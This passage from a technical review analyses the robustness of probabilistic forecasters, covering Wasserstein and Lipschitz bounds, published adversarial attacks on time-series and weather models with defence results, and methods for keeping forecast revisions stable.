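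The same argument limits the effect of an attack. If an attacker changes the reading by at most η, the distance between the model's distribution and the correct posterior for the true reading is at most Cη plus the model's error at the altered reading. Changing a reading of 1 to 0 can thus cause an error of at most about 1.7 cm. This bound is not useful if the attacker can push the reading to a rare value.

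These guarantees assume a small average error in W1, which not every training method minimises directly. Wasserstein generative adversarial networks do. Normalizing flows, which transform normal noise through invertible layers, minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead. A small divergence implies a small W1 if the outcomes are bounded, but a flow's outputs are unbounded, so Altekrüger and colleagues expect W1 to become small in practice without proving it.

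### Predictions built step by step

In a forecaster that feeds each predicted value back into itself, a constant of K for one step becomes at most Kⁿ for n steps. Over 24 hourly steps, this bound is about 80 for K = 1.2 and 0.08 for K = 0.9.

For a model that uses several past values, the bound Kⁿ can be much too large. Suppose the next value is 0.45 times the sum of the last two, plus normal noise. One step maps the last two values to the next pair, and its constant in Euclidean distance is 1.11, so the bound after 24 steps is about 13. The actual constant over 24 steps is 0.2. Multiplying the constants ignores that a difference stretched the most by one step comes out in a direction that the next step stretches less.

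Asadi and colleagues bound the error after n steps by Δ(1 + K + … + Kⁿ⁻¹) when the one-step error is at most Δ from every starting point. K can be the smaller of the Lipschitz constants of the model and the true process, which helps when the model is more sensitive than the process it imitates. The proof compares n steps of the model with n steps of the process through an intermediate path that takes n − 1 steps with one and the last step with the other. Either order works, so the smaller constant applies. The bound is exact for linear processes without randomness.

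With Δ = 0.1, a model constant of 1.2 and a process constant of 0.9, the error after 24 steps is at most 0.92. Using the model's constant alone would give a bound of 39. The refinement also limits how far the forecast can move. If the starting value changes by 1, the process moves by at most 0.08 after 24 steps. The model stays within 0.92 of the process for both starting values, so its forecast moves by at most 1.92. The model's constant alone would allow 80. Accuracy can therefore substitute for a small Lipschitz constant, but only if the model is accurate at every state it may reach, including those an attacker chooses.

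Total variation doesn't grow along such a chain, because applying any map to two distributions never increases the total variation between them, as Ernst and colleagues prove. Suppose a forecaster uses only the latest value, and its first forecast is a normal distribution with standard deviation 5. If a perturbation shifts that forecast by one unit, the total variation is 0.08, so the probability of any event at any later step changes by at most 8 percentage points, even if K is 1.2. For a forecaster with a longer memory, this guarantee holds only after the altered values have left the window.

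Sequential Bayesian learning is also a chain, since each posterior becomes the prior for the next measurement. An error at one stage changes the prior at the next, and Sprungk's constants for changes of prior can become very large. *A global Lipschitz stability perspective for understanding approximate approaches in Bayesian sequential* (2025) reports that the constants in earlier results depend on the evidence and establishes a global form of Lipschitz stability with respect to the prior.

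Diffusion and flow-based samplers build even a single prediction step by step. They start from random noise and move it in many small steps towards a plausible outcome, consulting the input y at each one. Suppose the direction of movement changes by at most ℓ per unit of change in the current position and by at most m per unit of change in y. Using the same random numbers for both inputs and adding up the small steps, as in the error bound above, gives

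W1 ≤ m‖y − y′‖ (e^ℓ − 1)/ℓ

for a sampler that runs for one unit of time. With m = 1, the factor is 1.7 for ℓ = 1 and about 2,200 for ℓ = 10. For conditional diffusion models, Altekrüger and colleagues bound the average error by the training loss plus a term for starting from pure noise. The constant in that bound also depends on how long the process runs and on how steeply the learned quantity, the gradient of the log density, can change.

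## Experiments that attack probabilistic forecasters

Attacks give a lower bound on how far a forecast can move in the worst case, whereas certificates give an upper bound. Dang-Nhu and colleagues developed the first attacks on probabilistic forecasters in 2020. An attacker usually computes the gradient of the output with respect to the input and follows it step by step. But a forecaster that draws sample paths returns different paths each time, even for the same input, so the attacker has no obvious output to differentiate.

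### Following a gradient through random draws

Models such as the DeepAR network generate a path one value at a time. At each step, the network computes a mean μ and a standard deviation σ from the preceding values, draws the next value from that normal distribution and feeds it back in. An attacker may want to push a statistic χ of the path, such as the return on a share after ten days, towards a false figure. To do so, the attacker needs the gradient of its expected value, which has no explicit formula. Dang-Nhu and colleagues compared two ways of estimating this gradient from samples.

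The score-function estimator leaves the sampled paths where they are and uses the change in their probabilities. A small change in the input makes some paths more likely and others less likely, so

gradient ≈ average over paths of χ(y) · ∇ log q(y | x + δ),

where q(y | x + δ) is the probability density of the path y given the perturbed history, and ∇ is the derivative with respect to δ.

The reparametrization estimator moves the paths instead. It draws a standard normal number z for each step and writes the next value as μ + zσ. With the z's held fixed, the path is a deterministic function of the input, so one can differentiate χ along each path and average the results.

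Suppose a model sees one past value, 100, and forecasts a normal distribution with that value as its mean and a standard deviation of 5. If the statistic is the next value itself, the true gradient is 1. Under reparametrization, every path moves exactly as much as the input, so a single path gives the right answer. The score-function estimate is also 1 on average, but its standard deviation is about 20 for a single path and 2.8 for 50 paths, the number that Dang-Nhu and colleagues used per gradient in their stock-market attacks. (Subtracting 100 from the statistic first would reduce 2.8 to 0.2, but their formula doesn't include this step.)

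Reparametrization fails for statistics that jump between values. For example, a limit order is recorded on each path as 1 if it goes through and 0 if it doesn't. A tiny change in the input almost never changes that value, so the estimated gradient is 0. Dang-Nhu and colleagues include limit orders among the statistics they forecast, but the attacks they report target share returns and electricity consumption at a single hour.

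They trained their own recurrent network on 1990s share prices of S&P 500 companies, with 241 daily prices as input and the next ten as output. A simple rule turned each forecast into a decision to buy, sell or do neither, and the attacker tried to force the wrong decision. With a budget of 0.1, which is enough to change each of the 241 prices by 0.64 per cent, the attack succeeded roughly 80 per cent of the time, and reparametrization succeeded in 16 per cent more cases than the score function. In a second test, a trader bought the shares with the highest predicted returns and sold those with the lowest. A budget of 0.016 was enough to make the trader lose money, assuming the attacker could alter every input without affecting the real prices.

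The electricity test used DeepAR itself, with a week of hourly consumption as input. The attacker aimed to make the forecast for the 18th hour 50 per cent too high or too low. With a budget of 1.0, equivalent to changing each of the 168 input values by 7.7 per cent, the forecast was at least 20 per cent too low for 70 per cent of the series. If the 20 per cent is relative to the original mean forecast, as the attacker's target was, the predictive distribution moved by at least a fifth of that mean in W1 in those cases.

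### Testing smoothing and noisy training

Yoon and colleagues used the same kind of attack in 2022 to test their defences. They trained DeepAR on daily exchange rates, the daily series from the M4 forecasting competition, and hourly road traffic and electricity consumption. For each dataset they compared a plain model, the same model with randomized smoothing, a model trained on data with 10 per cent noise, and a model with both defences. They used 100 sample paths to compute the attack and to make the forecasts, and averaged the results over ten runs.

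The table gives the normalized deviation (ND), in per cent, of forecasts one step ahead. ND is the sum of the point forecasts' absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute true values. Smoothing used noise of 50 per cent, except on electricity, where it used 10 per cent.

| Dataset | Budget | Plain | Smoothing | Noisy training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
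| Exchange rates | 1.0 | 28.4 | 26.0 | 13.3 | 12.4 |
| M4 daily | 0 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| M4 daily | 1.0 | 39.8 | 36.9 | 24.7 | 23.6 |
| Traffic | 0 | 14.6 | 19.6 | 14.9 | 18.6 |
| Traffic | 1.0 | 56.1 | 48.9 | 54.8 | 52.0 |
| Electricity | 0 | 7.1 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Electricity | 1.0 | 55.5 | 55.8 | 40.2 | 40.3 |

On exchange rates, noisy training, which has no certificate, cut the error under attack by more than half, while smoothing alone cut it by less than a tenth. On electricity, smoothing made almost no difference under attack. On traffic, smoothing was the best defence at this budget, but it did worse than the plain model when there was no attack and at a budget of 0.2, where its error was 24.0 per cent and the plain model's was 22.0 per cent.

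Noisy training could also increase the error under heavy attack. With an attack budget of 1.4, the error on the last of the 14 days in the M4 forecasts was 44.2 per cent for the plain model, 49.3 per cent for the noise-trained model and 39.2 per cent for the plain model with smoothing. Without an attack, noisy training lowered the error averaged over all horizons on all three datasets for which Yoon and colleagues report that figure.

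A budget of 1.0 is large. It lets the attacker change each of the 120 past values that the exchange-rate model reads by about 9 per cent, or a single value by 100 per cent. The plain model's usual error one day ahead is only 0.8 per cent, so a record altered this much would look strange to anyone who checked it. With a budget of 0.2, which allows a change of 1.8 per cent to each value, the plain model's error was 6.8 per cent and the noise-trained model's was 1.9 per cent.

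Plain DeepAR's result of 6.8 per cent is small compared with that of a common exchange-rate benchmark, which forecasts by repeating the latest value. The best attack on that benchmark applies the whole budget to the latest value, so a budget of 0.2 moves the forecast by 20 per cent. By this measure, plain DeepAR was about three times as robust as the benchmark. But the attack on DeepAR may have missed the worst perturbation, which would make the model look more robust than it is. Yoon and colleagues ran the search with several targets and several penalties on the size of the perturbation, then kept the most damaging result within the budget. Such a search can leave part of the budget unused.

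The attack may also explain why some errors level off as the budget grows. On the electricity data, the plain model's error was 53.5 per cent at a budget of 0.8 and 55.9 per cent at 1.4. The attack pushes the forecast towards a fixed false value, and a larger budget adds no error once the forecast reaches it, so small differences between models at the highest budgets mean little.

The smoothing certificate doesn't explain the gains at these budgets either. A budget of 1.0 is twice the smoothing noise of 0.5, so under the quantile limits given earlier, the new median could fall anywhere between the old 2nd and 98th percentiles, even if we ignore the mismatch between relative noise and the theorem.

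All these networks were small by current standards, and Yoon and colleagues trained them on one dataset at a time. The results may not carry over to large pretrained forecasters. A later study tested six of them.

### From forecast error to Wasserstein distance

The definition of ε–η robustness compares two predictive distributions, but ND compares a point forecast with the outcome. The two are related if the point forecast is the mean. For one series, let m be the mean forecast before the attack, m′ the mean forecast after it and y the outcome. Then

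|m′ − y| − |m − y| ≤ |m′ − m| ≤ W1.

Summing over the series and dividing by the total size of the outcomes shows that the average W1, as a fraction of the average outcome size, is at least the rise in ND. For exchange rates and a budget of 1.0, the plain model's predictive distributions therefore moved on average by at least 27.6 per cent of the average rate. The lower bound is 24.5 per cent with smoothing, 12.0 per cent with noisy training and 11.0 per cent with both.

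These lower bounds can show that a model is fragile, but not that one model is more robust than another. Suppose the attack shifted the plain forecast by 27.6 points without changing its spread, making W1 27.6 as well. If it shifted a normally distributed smoothed forecast by 24.5 points and also raised its standard deviation by 30 points, W1 for the smoothed model would be 31.5, which is larger than the plain model's even though the smoothed model's error is smaller.

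A perturbation that changed only the spread, as in the warehouse example, would not affect ND. The search was also unlikely to find such a perturbation, because it looked for ones that move the mean.

The lower bound requires the point forecast to be the mean. Yoon and colleagues aim the attack at the mean but do not state whether they compute ND from the mean or the median of the 100 paths. One step ahead, the choice makes little difference for the unsmoothed models if their output distribution is symmetric, such as a normal or Student's t, because the mean and median coincide. Smoothed forecasts, which pool many distributions, and forecasts many steps ahead may not be symmetric. If ND uses the median of these forecasts, a rise in error gives no lower bound on W1, because the median can jump when very little mass moves.

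Measuring W1 directly from the 100 paths before the attack and the 100 after it would have taken little extra work. The result would need a correction for chance, because the W1 distance between two sets of 100 draws from the same normal distribution is about 0.18 standard deviations on average. This sampling noise would hide small movements, but not ones as large as those on exchange rates.

### Attacks through other series

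Liu and colleagues tested whether an attacker who cannot alter a series can still spoil its forecast by altering other series. Their model, DeepVAR, forecasts ten related series together. In the electricity test, the attacker tried to spoil the forecast of one customer's consumption 24 hours ahead by altering only the records of the other nine, changing each value by up to half of the largest past value.

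One version of the attack computes a perturbation for all nine series, then keeps it only for the few series with the largest changes. The second learns a probability distribution over perturbations and samples from it. Its limit on the number of altered series applies only on average, so a single sample may alter more series than the limit.

Liu and colleagues tested three defences. The first is training on noisy data, and the second combines this training with smoothing. In the third, the mini-max defence, a generator learns to produce the most damaging perturbations it can while the forecaster learns to predict well despite them. The table gives the weighted quantile loss (lower is better), averaged over quantile levels from 0.1 to 0.9 and divided by the size of the outcomes.

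| Data and attack | Limit on series altered | No defence | Noisy training | Noisy training and smoothing | Mini-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, fixed | 0 | 0.285 | 0.229 | 0.218 | 0.215 |
| Electricity, fixed | 5 | 0.577 | 0.555 | 0.556 | 0.527 |
| Electricity, fixed | 9 | 0.828 | 0.841 | 0.833 | 0.750 |
| Electricity, random | 1 | 0.436 | 0.592 | 0.594 | 0.494 |
| Electricity, random | 9 | 1.032 | 0.814 | 0.892 | 0.647 |
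| Traffic, fixed | 0 | 0.228 | 0.157 | 0.153 | 0.184 |
| Traffic, fixed | 3 | 0.215 | 0.188 | 0.189 | 0.169 |
| Traffic, fixed | 9 | 0.464 | 0.406 | 0.424 | 0.197 |

Altering five other customers' records doubled the loss, but the attack had to account for the dependence between series. When Liu and colleagues computed a perturbation of one customer's series using a model of that series alone, the loss on the target rose from 0.288 to 0.322. A perturbation computed using the joint model raised it to 0.390.

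Smoothing added little to noisy training. Under the random attack on a single electricity series, all three defences did worse than no defence. The mini-max defence did best on traffic. The attack there targeted two series and was allowed to alter up to nine others, which covered all eight that remained, yet the loss barely rose. On electricity, the mini-max defence had only a small advantage under the fixed attack, at 0.750 against 0.828, and both figures had error bars of about 0.4.

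Quantile loss scores the whole predictive distribution, so it can detect a change of spread that ND would miss. This score doubles the loss, so the loss at any of the nine levels changes by at most 1.8 units for each unit that the quantile moves. With no defence and nine altered series, the loss on electricity rose by 0.543, so the nine quantiles must have moved by an average of at least 30 per cent of consumption. This average gap between matching quantiles is the closest approximation to W1 that a nine-level grid allows.

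The score still compares each forecast with the outcome, not with the forecast made before the attack. On the traffic dataset, altering three other series lowered the undefended model's loss from 0.228 to 0.215. A distance between the forecasts before and after the attack could not have decreased, because it is zero without an attack and never negative.

The choice of score can reverse the ranking of the models. Under the fixed attack on nine electricity series, the mini-max model had a lower quantile loss than the undefended model, but the average percentage error of its mean forecast was higher, at 125 per cent compared with 101 per cent. This may be partly because the percentage error gives more weight to hours with low consumption.

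### Attacks on whole distributions and on weather forecasts

*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) studies attacks on models that average their predictions over the posterior distribution of their parameters. This averaging does not guarantee protection against attacks, although some early studies suggested that it protects models. One of the paper's attacks pushes an expected value towards a target, much like the attack by Dang-Nhu and colleagues. In the other, the attacker specifies an entire false distribution and looks for the perturbation that brings the model's prediction closest to it. The attacker could therefore make the model overconfident without changing the mean.

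This attack does compare distributions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the attacker's false distribution to the perturbed prediction. That divergence does not measure how far the prediction has moved from the original, and one cannot convert a divergence into W1 without knowing the spread.

How much an attack on the mean misses depends on the model. Arce and colleagues begin with a linear regression on two input variables, with true coefficients of −1 and 2, noise of variance 1 and 700 training observations. The predictive variance is about 1 + r²/701, where r is the length of the input vector. Moving an input from length 1 to length 3 raises the variance only from 1.001 to 1.013, while the mean can move by about 4.5. An attack on the mean therefore achieves nearly all the possible change in the predictive distribution. A network such as DeepAR computes its standard deviation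 separately at every step, so its variance is not restricted in this way.

In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked GenCast, a Google model that generates many possible futures for the global atmosphere by turning random noise into weather maps. The attacker knows the model completely and adds small errors to the two most recent weather states. The errors in each variable must average to zero and stay within the usual measurement uncertainty.

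Imgrund and colleagues report that altering less than 0.1 per cent of the measurements, a smaller share than a single polar-orbiting satellite supplies, was enough to produce forecasts of extreme wind, rain or heat that would not occur. Such changes could also hide real events, for example by shifting the predicted path of Hurricane Katrina away from New Orleans. Even under ideal conditions for the defender, fewer than 3.1 per cent of the manipulations were detectable. Since no certified weather models exist yet, the researchers argue for delaying large-scale use of such systems unless the data sources are fully trustworthy.

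The attack optimises a weather value in a chosen region, such as the lowest wind speed around London, rather than a distance between distributions. Its effect on the expected value would still give a lower bound on W1. If the distance between two wind maps is defined as their largest difference at any point in the region, the lowest wind speed differs between them by at most that distance. By duality, an attack that raises the expected lowest wind speed by 10 metres per second therefore moves the joint distribution of the region's winds by at least 10 in W1.

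*Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) also uses GenCast, but to find physically plausible changes to the atmosphere rather than errors that exploit flaws in the model. A large W1 between the original and changed forecasts would be evidence of poor robustness if a falsified satellite reading caused it, but not if the atmosphere had really changed, because the correct forecast would then change too.

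## How forecasts change when new data arrive

Most changes to a forecaster's input are routine updates rather than attacks or errors. A shop records new sales every evening, so its forecast for Friday changes on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. Each revision is measured by comparing the predictive distributions for Friday before and after the latest observation. This is the moving-window case of ε–η robustness. Both distributions can be correct, so a large W1 is harder to interpret here than under an attack.

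### The cost of revisions

When a forecast changes, a planner who has already ordered stock may have to pay extra for units added late or a penalty for cancelled ones. Van Belle, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts*, isolate this cost in a simulation. A seller of perishable goods places an order three periods ahead and can revise it twice, at rising cost. Two forecasters predict demand. Each gives half its probability to the true distribution and half to one whose centre is off by 8 units at first, then by 4, then by 2. The stable forecaster always errs in the same direction, while the unstable one switches direction at every update.

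At the first update, half of the probability mass moves by 4 units for the stable forecaster (W1 = 2) and by 12 units for the unstable one (W1 = 6). Yet their average CRPS, which measures accuracy, is practically the same at every horizon. The seller earned between 0.8 and 3.5 per cent more with the stable forecaster when ordering early, but the same with either when waiting for the last forecast.

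Loss of trust is harder to quantify. Van Belle and colleagues quote a forecaster who told the economist William Nordhaus in the 1980s that he smoothed his numbers because "a more accurate but jumpy forecast would drive his customers crazy". *Using dynamic loss weighting to boost improvements in forecast stability* (2024) adds that users who distrust a forecast may adjust it by hand without good reason.

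### Smoothing over future steps

To limit revisions, Yoon and colleagues adapt randomized smoothing to forecasters that feed each value back in to predict the next. They add noise only to the values that come after the history.

Suppose the history ends on Sunday. To forecast Tuesday, the model needs a value for Monday. Until Monday evening it uses its own mean forecast, and afterwards it uses the observed figure. In both cases the algorithm adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to Monday's value, runs the model, and repeats both steps with fresh noise. The pooled draws form the forecast for Tuesday. The algorithm then uses their mean, again with noise, as Tuesday's value in the forecast for Wednesday.

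The new observation therefore matters only through its difference d from the mean forecast. If the model's tail probabilities are bounded as in the earlier smoothing result, Tuesday's forecast moves by at most Cd in W1, and so does its mean. The inputs to Wednesday's forecast now differ by d on Monday and by up to Cd on Tuesday. Yoon and colleagues add the two, which limits Wednesday's movement to C(1 + C)d. If C is the same at every step, the limit for the jth day after the observation is

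C(1 + C)ʲ⁻¹ d.

For C = 1 and j = 29, the longest overlap in the experiments, this limit is about 268 million times d. Adding the two differences makes the limit looser than necessary, because they affect separate inputs and their combined Euclidean length is at most √(1 + C²) d. Using this length instead gives a limit of C(1 + C²)^((j−1)/2) d, or about 16,000 times d. For C = 0.2, the same correction lowers the factor from 33 to 0.35. But by the duality bound given earlier, guaranteeing C = 0.2 requires noise four times as large as the largest average distance of any forecast from a fixed value, which would obscure most observations.

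The method also distorts the spread of the forecast. In the earlier random walk, with daily steps of standard deviation 1, the correct forecast h days ahead has standard deviation √h. The smoothed forecaster passes on only the mean and replaces the accumulated uncertainty with its own noise, so its standard deviation stays at √(1 + σ²) from the second day onwards. With σ = 1, its standard deviation ten days ahead is 1.4 instead of 3.2. For the same reason, its forecast for Tuesday does not narrow when Monday's value matches its forecast, so it passes the robustness test that the correct forecaster failed.

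### One false observation

Yoon and colleagues tested the method on DeepAR by appending one more observation to each series, with its true value multiplied by a factor between 0.1 and 10. They then compared the point forecasts made with and without the added observation, on the dates that both covered. The table gives the sum of the absolute changes as a percentage of the sum of the original forecasts, averaged over ten runs.

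| Dataset | Appended value | Plain | Future smoothing | Noisy training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | Correct | 0.3 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Exchange rates | Doubled | 15.0 | 10.1 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Exchange rates | Tenfold | 39.1 | 34.7 | 19.0 | 17.8 |
| M4 daily | Correct | 0.7 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| M4 daily | Doubled | 26.9 | 18.5 | 9.7 | 9.9 |
| M4 daily | Tenfold | 72.3 | 68.1 | 61.9 | 59.7 |
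| Electricity | Correct | 1.7 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Electricity | Doubled | 8.8 | 8.7 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Electricity | Tenfold | 43.5 | 37.9 | 29.1 | 27.6 |

As in the attack experiments, noisy training helped more than smoothing. On the traffic data, where the smoothing noise was smallest, smoothing reduced the change in the forecast after an observation was multiplied by ten only from 17.0 to 16.7 per cent. Even the plain model limits the effect of such an error considerably, since a forecast that repeats the latest exchange rate would have changed by about 900 per cent.

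When the new observation was correct, smoothing made the forecasts less consistent, possibly in part because of sampling noise. On exchange rates, the smoothing noise was as large as the scale of the series. Doubling the observation, a change of roughly that size, moved the unsmoothed forecasts by 15 per cent. If the noise moves each forecast by a similar amount, the average of 100 noisy runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 per cent, and two such averages would typically differ by 1.7 per cent even without new data. Averaging more runs would reduce this difference.

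A user would want to know how far the forecast based on the false observation is from the one based on the true observation. The experiment doesn't measure this distance directly, but the triangle inequality gives a range. For a tenfold exchange rate, the distance is between 38.8 and 39.4 per cent for the plain model and between 32.3 and 37.1 per cent with smoothing, so smoothing reduces the shift. A simple plausibility check would reduce it more, because it would reject an exchange rate ten times the previous day's. Even the smallest error that Yoon and colleagues tabulate is 50 per cent.

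These figures measure how much forecasts change, whereas the attack experiments scored forecasts against outcomes. But the figures cover only point forecasts, so they give at best a lower bound on the average W1 and don't capture the distortion of the spread described above.

### Training for stability

Another line of research trains models to keep revisions small, but nearly all of it concerns point forecasts. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) cites one exception, a 2024 paper by Van Belle, Crevits, Caljon and Verbeke, whose network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each future period. For normal distributions, the 2-Wasserstein distance and the Kullback–Leibler divergence have simple formulas in terms of these two numbers, so the training loss can include either one as a penalty on differences between successive forecasts.

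Van Belle and colleagues report that moderate penalties made the normal forecasts more stable without making them less accurate. In earlier work on point forecasts, such penalties had sometimes also improved accuracy, but they did not clearly do so for distributions. A possible reason is that a forecast should narrow as its date approaches, and the penalty discourages this. In the random walk, when the standard deviation falls from 1.41 to 1, the 2-Wasserstein distance between the two forecasts is 0.41 even if the mean does not change.

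The 2026 method drops the normal assumption. Its network, called StableSQF, outputs a quantile function made of 30 straight pieces for each future period, none of which may slope downwards. During training, the network makes one forecast from a window of past values and another from the window that ends one period earlier. The loss is

(1 − λ) · CRPS + λ · W1,

where the CRPS is averaged over both forecasts and W1 over the periods that they share. Both are divided by the average change between successive observations, so that large series don't dominate. At λ = 0 the network trains for accuracy alone.

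Van Belle and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. For 48,000 monthly series from the M4 competition, they forecast six months ahead from 13 successive starting points. For daily sales of 3,049 Walmart products from the M5 competition, they forecast 14 days ahead from 15 starting points. They measured W1 directly between successive predictive distributions, at 100 quantile levels. The table shows how much W1 fell for a given rise in CRPS. It also includes a simpler method that averages each new set of quantiles with the previous averaged forecast for the same date.

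| Rise in CRPS | M4, StableSQF | M4, averaging | M5, StableSQF | M5, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 26.1% | 13.3% | 60.4% | 44.5% |
| 1% | 29.9% | 23.2% | 65.0% | 59.5% |
| 2.5% | 44.5% | 33.5% | 78.3% | 81.8% |
| 5% | 56.6% | 46.5% | 86.0% | – |
| 10% | 68.9% | 62.3% | 91.5% | – |

The gaps are there because averaging had already eliminated all revisions on M5 while raising the CRPS by 4.3 per cent. With full weight on the old forecast, averaging keeps the first forecast made for each date. On M4 this raised the CRPS by 29.2 per cent. Training StableSQF with a very large λ (0.875) was worse, raising the CRPS by 46.8 per cent without quite eliminating the revisions.

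The figures come from a single training run per setting. Van Belle and colleagues interpolated between settings on the test data, but a user would have to choose λ beforehand. The results also describe how far forecasts move on average under genuine updates, so a model trained this way might still react strongly to a rare false value.

Because W1 is an average over quantile levels, the penalty can weight some levels more than others. Multiplying the gap at level u by (2u − 1)² emphasises the tails, which suits a warehouse that stocks up to a high percentile. At a 1 per cent rise in CRPS on M4, this weighting reduced movement in the tails by 50.5 per cent, compared with 39.9 per cent for the unweighted penalty, but accuracy in the tails fell by 3.9 instead of 2.4 per cent. The weight u(1 − u) was meant to emphasise the centre, but it reduced movement by about 28 per cent in both the centre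 and the tails, so it only stopped the tails from receiving most of the stabilisation.

### Disagreement among forecasters

Cumings-Menon and colleagues define disagreement among people's forecasts for the same date as the average squared 2-Wasserstein distance of the forecasts from a central distribution, chosen to minimize that average. For normal forecasts, this disagreement equals the variance of the forecasters' means plus the variance of their standard deviations. For other forecasts, this sum is a lower bound, and any excess comes from differences in shape.

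In the European Central Bank's survey, which had about 50 respondents in each of 76 quarters, differences in means and standard deviations accounted for almost all the disagreement. But the evidence about the tails is weak, because the survey's outermost intervals are open-ended and the researchers had to assume a width for them. For economic growth, disagreement about both the mean and the standard deviation rose with the horizon. For inflation, disagreement about the mean fell at long horizons, which the researchers attribute to the bank's aim of keeping inflation just below 2 per cent. The aim gives forecasters a common long-run value, but they can still differ on how reliably the bank will achieve it.

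A second test used 21 artificial forecasters with the same statistical model of the American economy. They all used genuine data and differed only in how many recent quarters they included, from 50 to 150. Disagreement about the mean peaked around 2004, 2009 and 2015, when the forecasters weighted new shocks differently. Disagreement about the spread declined between 1998 and 2019, as the volatile years before 1985 dropped out of the longer data windows.

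When a forecaster revises a normal forecast, the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions is the squared change in the mean plus the squared change in the standard deviation. Analysts can therefore report narrowing separately from a shift in the mean, instead of counting both as instability.

### Warranted and unwarranted revision

The main objection to rewarding stability is that good forecasts should move when informative data arrive, as the correct posteriors did in the gauge example. Probability theory even determines how far they should move on average. If a forecaster's probabilities are correct given what it knows, then

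old variance = average new variance + average squared change of the mean.

Suppose the forecast for Friday's sales has a standard deviation of 10 crates on Monday and 8 on Tuesday, whatever data arrive in between. The mean should then move by √(100 − 64) = 6 crates in root-mean-square terms. If the changes are normally distributed, their average absolute size is 4.8 crates, so the average W1 between the two forecasts is at least 4.8. A forecaster with a smaller average W1 is ignoring information or misstating the uncertainty. A forecaster whose mean typically moves by 12 crates is overreacting or misstating the uncertainty.

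A correct forecaster's next revision of the mean must also be zero on average, whatever has happened so far, because any predictable change should already be in the forecast. Both forecasters in the perishable-goods simulation fail this check, although the stable one is cheaper to use. When the initial error is upwards, the stable forecaster lowers its mean by 2 and then by 1, while the unstable one lowers it by 6 and then raises it by 3. In either case, a customer who noticed the pattern could predict the second revision from the first.

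Simulated data let researchers compare a model's forecasts with those the true process would produce. Pritularga and Kourentzes did this for point forecasts in a 2024 inventory study, which Van Belle and colleagues summarise. Forecasts that changed less than those of the true process led to better stock decisions, as long as accuracy did not suffer much. Even a warranted revision can therefore be too costly to act on, and how much forecasts should change depends on the cost of changing a plan.

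If a firm retrains its model whenever data arrive, part of the change in its forecast comes from refitting the model rather than from new information about the future. Running the old model on the new data separates the two effects. Van Belle and colleagues cite work by Spiliotis and Petropoulos in which updating less often made forecasts from exponential smoothing, a method that weights recent observations most, more stable with similar or better accuracy. Updating less often made forecasts from a model built from decision trees slightly less stable.

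When the process behind real data is unknown, forecast revisions can be judged only by their effect on accuracy. The StableSQF penalty treats all revisions alike, and only the CRPS term protects the warranted ones. The CRPS reacts weakly to small shifts, so the stability gained on M5 with little loss of accuracy does not show that most of the revisions there were unwarranted. If a correct normal forecast moves by a fraction a of its standard deviation, keeping the old forecast raises the expected CRPS by a proportion of only about a²/2, or about 0.5 per cent for a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation.

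If the forecasts are treated as normal and the revisions as pure shifts, the unpenalised network's average revisions were about that size on M5 and about 0.4 standard deviations on M4. Had they all been warranted, using the forecast from one update earlier should have raised the CRPS by roughly 0.5 per cent on M5 and 8 per cent on M4. The measured increases were 1.2 and 12.0 per cent. The estimate is rough, and it is low because revisions vary in size and skipping large ones raises the CRPS disproportionately. The comparison gives no sign that the network was overreacting on either dataset. The increase was smaller on M5 because new data changed the forecasts less there, and skipping small warranted revisions raises the CRPS only slightly.

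## Comparing the stability of different models

To find which model reacts least to small changes in its input, one can give all the models the same inputs and perturbations, measure how far each predictive distribution moves in W1, and rank the models by the result. But the ranking can depend on the number of samples, the chosen scale or the quality of the attack as much as on the models.

### The sampling floor

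When a model returns sample paths, two sets of draws from the same forecast differ by chance. The W1 between them is therefore above zero even if the forecast has not changed. To calculate this sampling floor, let F(t) be the probability of an outcome of at most t, and take two independent sets of n draws. The shares of draws at or below t differ by an amount with mean 0 and variance 2F(t)(1 − F(t))/n. For large n, this difference is roughly normal, so its average absolute size is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. By the area formula, integrating over t gives

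average W1 ≈ (2/√(πn)) ∫ √(F(t)(1 − F(t))) dt.

For a normal forecast with standard deviation σ, the integral is 1.61σ, so the floor is about 1.82σ/√n. With 100 draws it is 0.18σ, and reducing it to a tenth of that takes 10,000 draws. (For a Student's t forecast with two degrees of freedom the integral is infinite, and the floor shrinks more slowly.)

The floor is proportional to the spread, so it favours models with narrow forecasts. Suppose two models ignore their inputs and always forecast the same normal distribution, one with a standard deviation of 5 crates and the other with 20. Both are perfectly stable, but with 100 draws the measured distances average 0.9 and 3.6 crates, so the first model appears four times as stable.

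Subtracting the floor from every measurement would overcorrect. If a perturbation shifts the narrower forecast by 5 crates, nearly all the quantile gaps have the same sign and their random errors largely cancel. The measured W1 is about 5, with a standard error of 0.7, so subtracting 0.9 would make it too small. A better check is to pool the two sets of draws, split them at random many times and record the W1 of each split. This shows which distances chance alone can produce.

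An attack adds another bias because it keeps the perturbation with the largest measured effect. If 100 candidate perturbations have no effect and each gets fresh draws, the largest measured W1 is typically about 0.4σ. Measuring the chosen perturbation again with new draws removes this bias.

Using the same random numbers for both inputs can remove the floor. If a model computes each draw as μ + σz and reuses the z's, an unchanged forecast gives identical draws, and the measured distance is exact when only μ changes. This works only if the model turns the same random numbers into similar outcomes for similar inputs. The earlier generator cos(z + 100y) doesn't do this, so its measured distance still depends on chance. Running the same input twice with the same random numbers would not reveal the problem, because the measured distance is then always 0.

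Models that output quantiles or parameters have no sampling floor, but quantile grids omit the tails, as in the demand forecast. Reducing every model's forecast to the same grid makes the comparison fairer, because the tails are then omitted for all of them.

### Distances between whole paths

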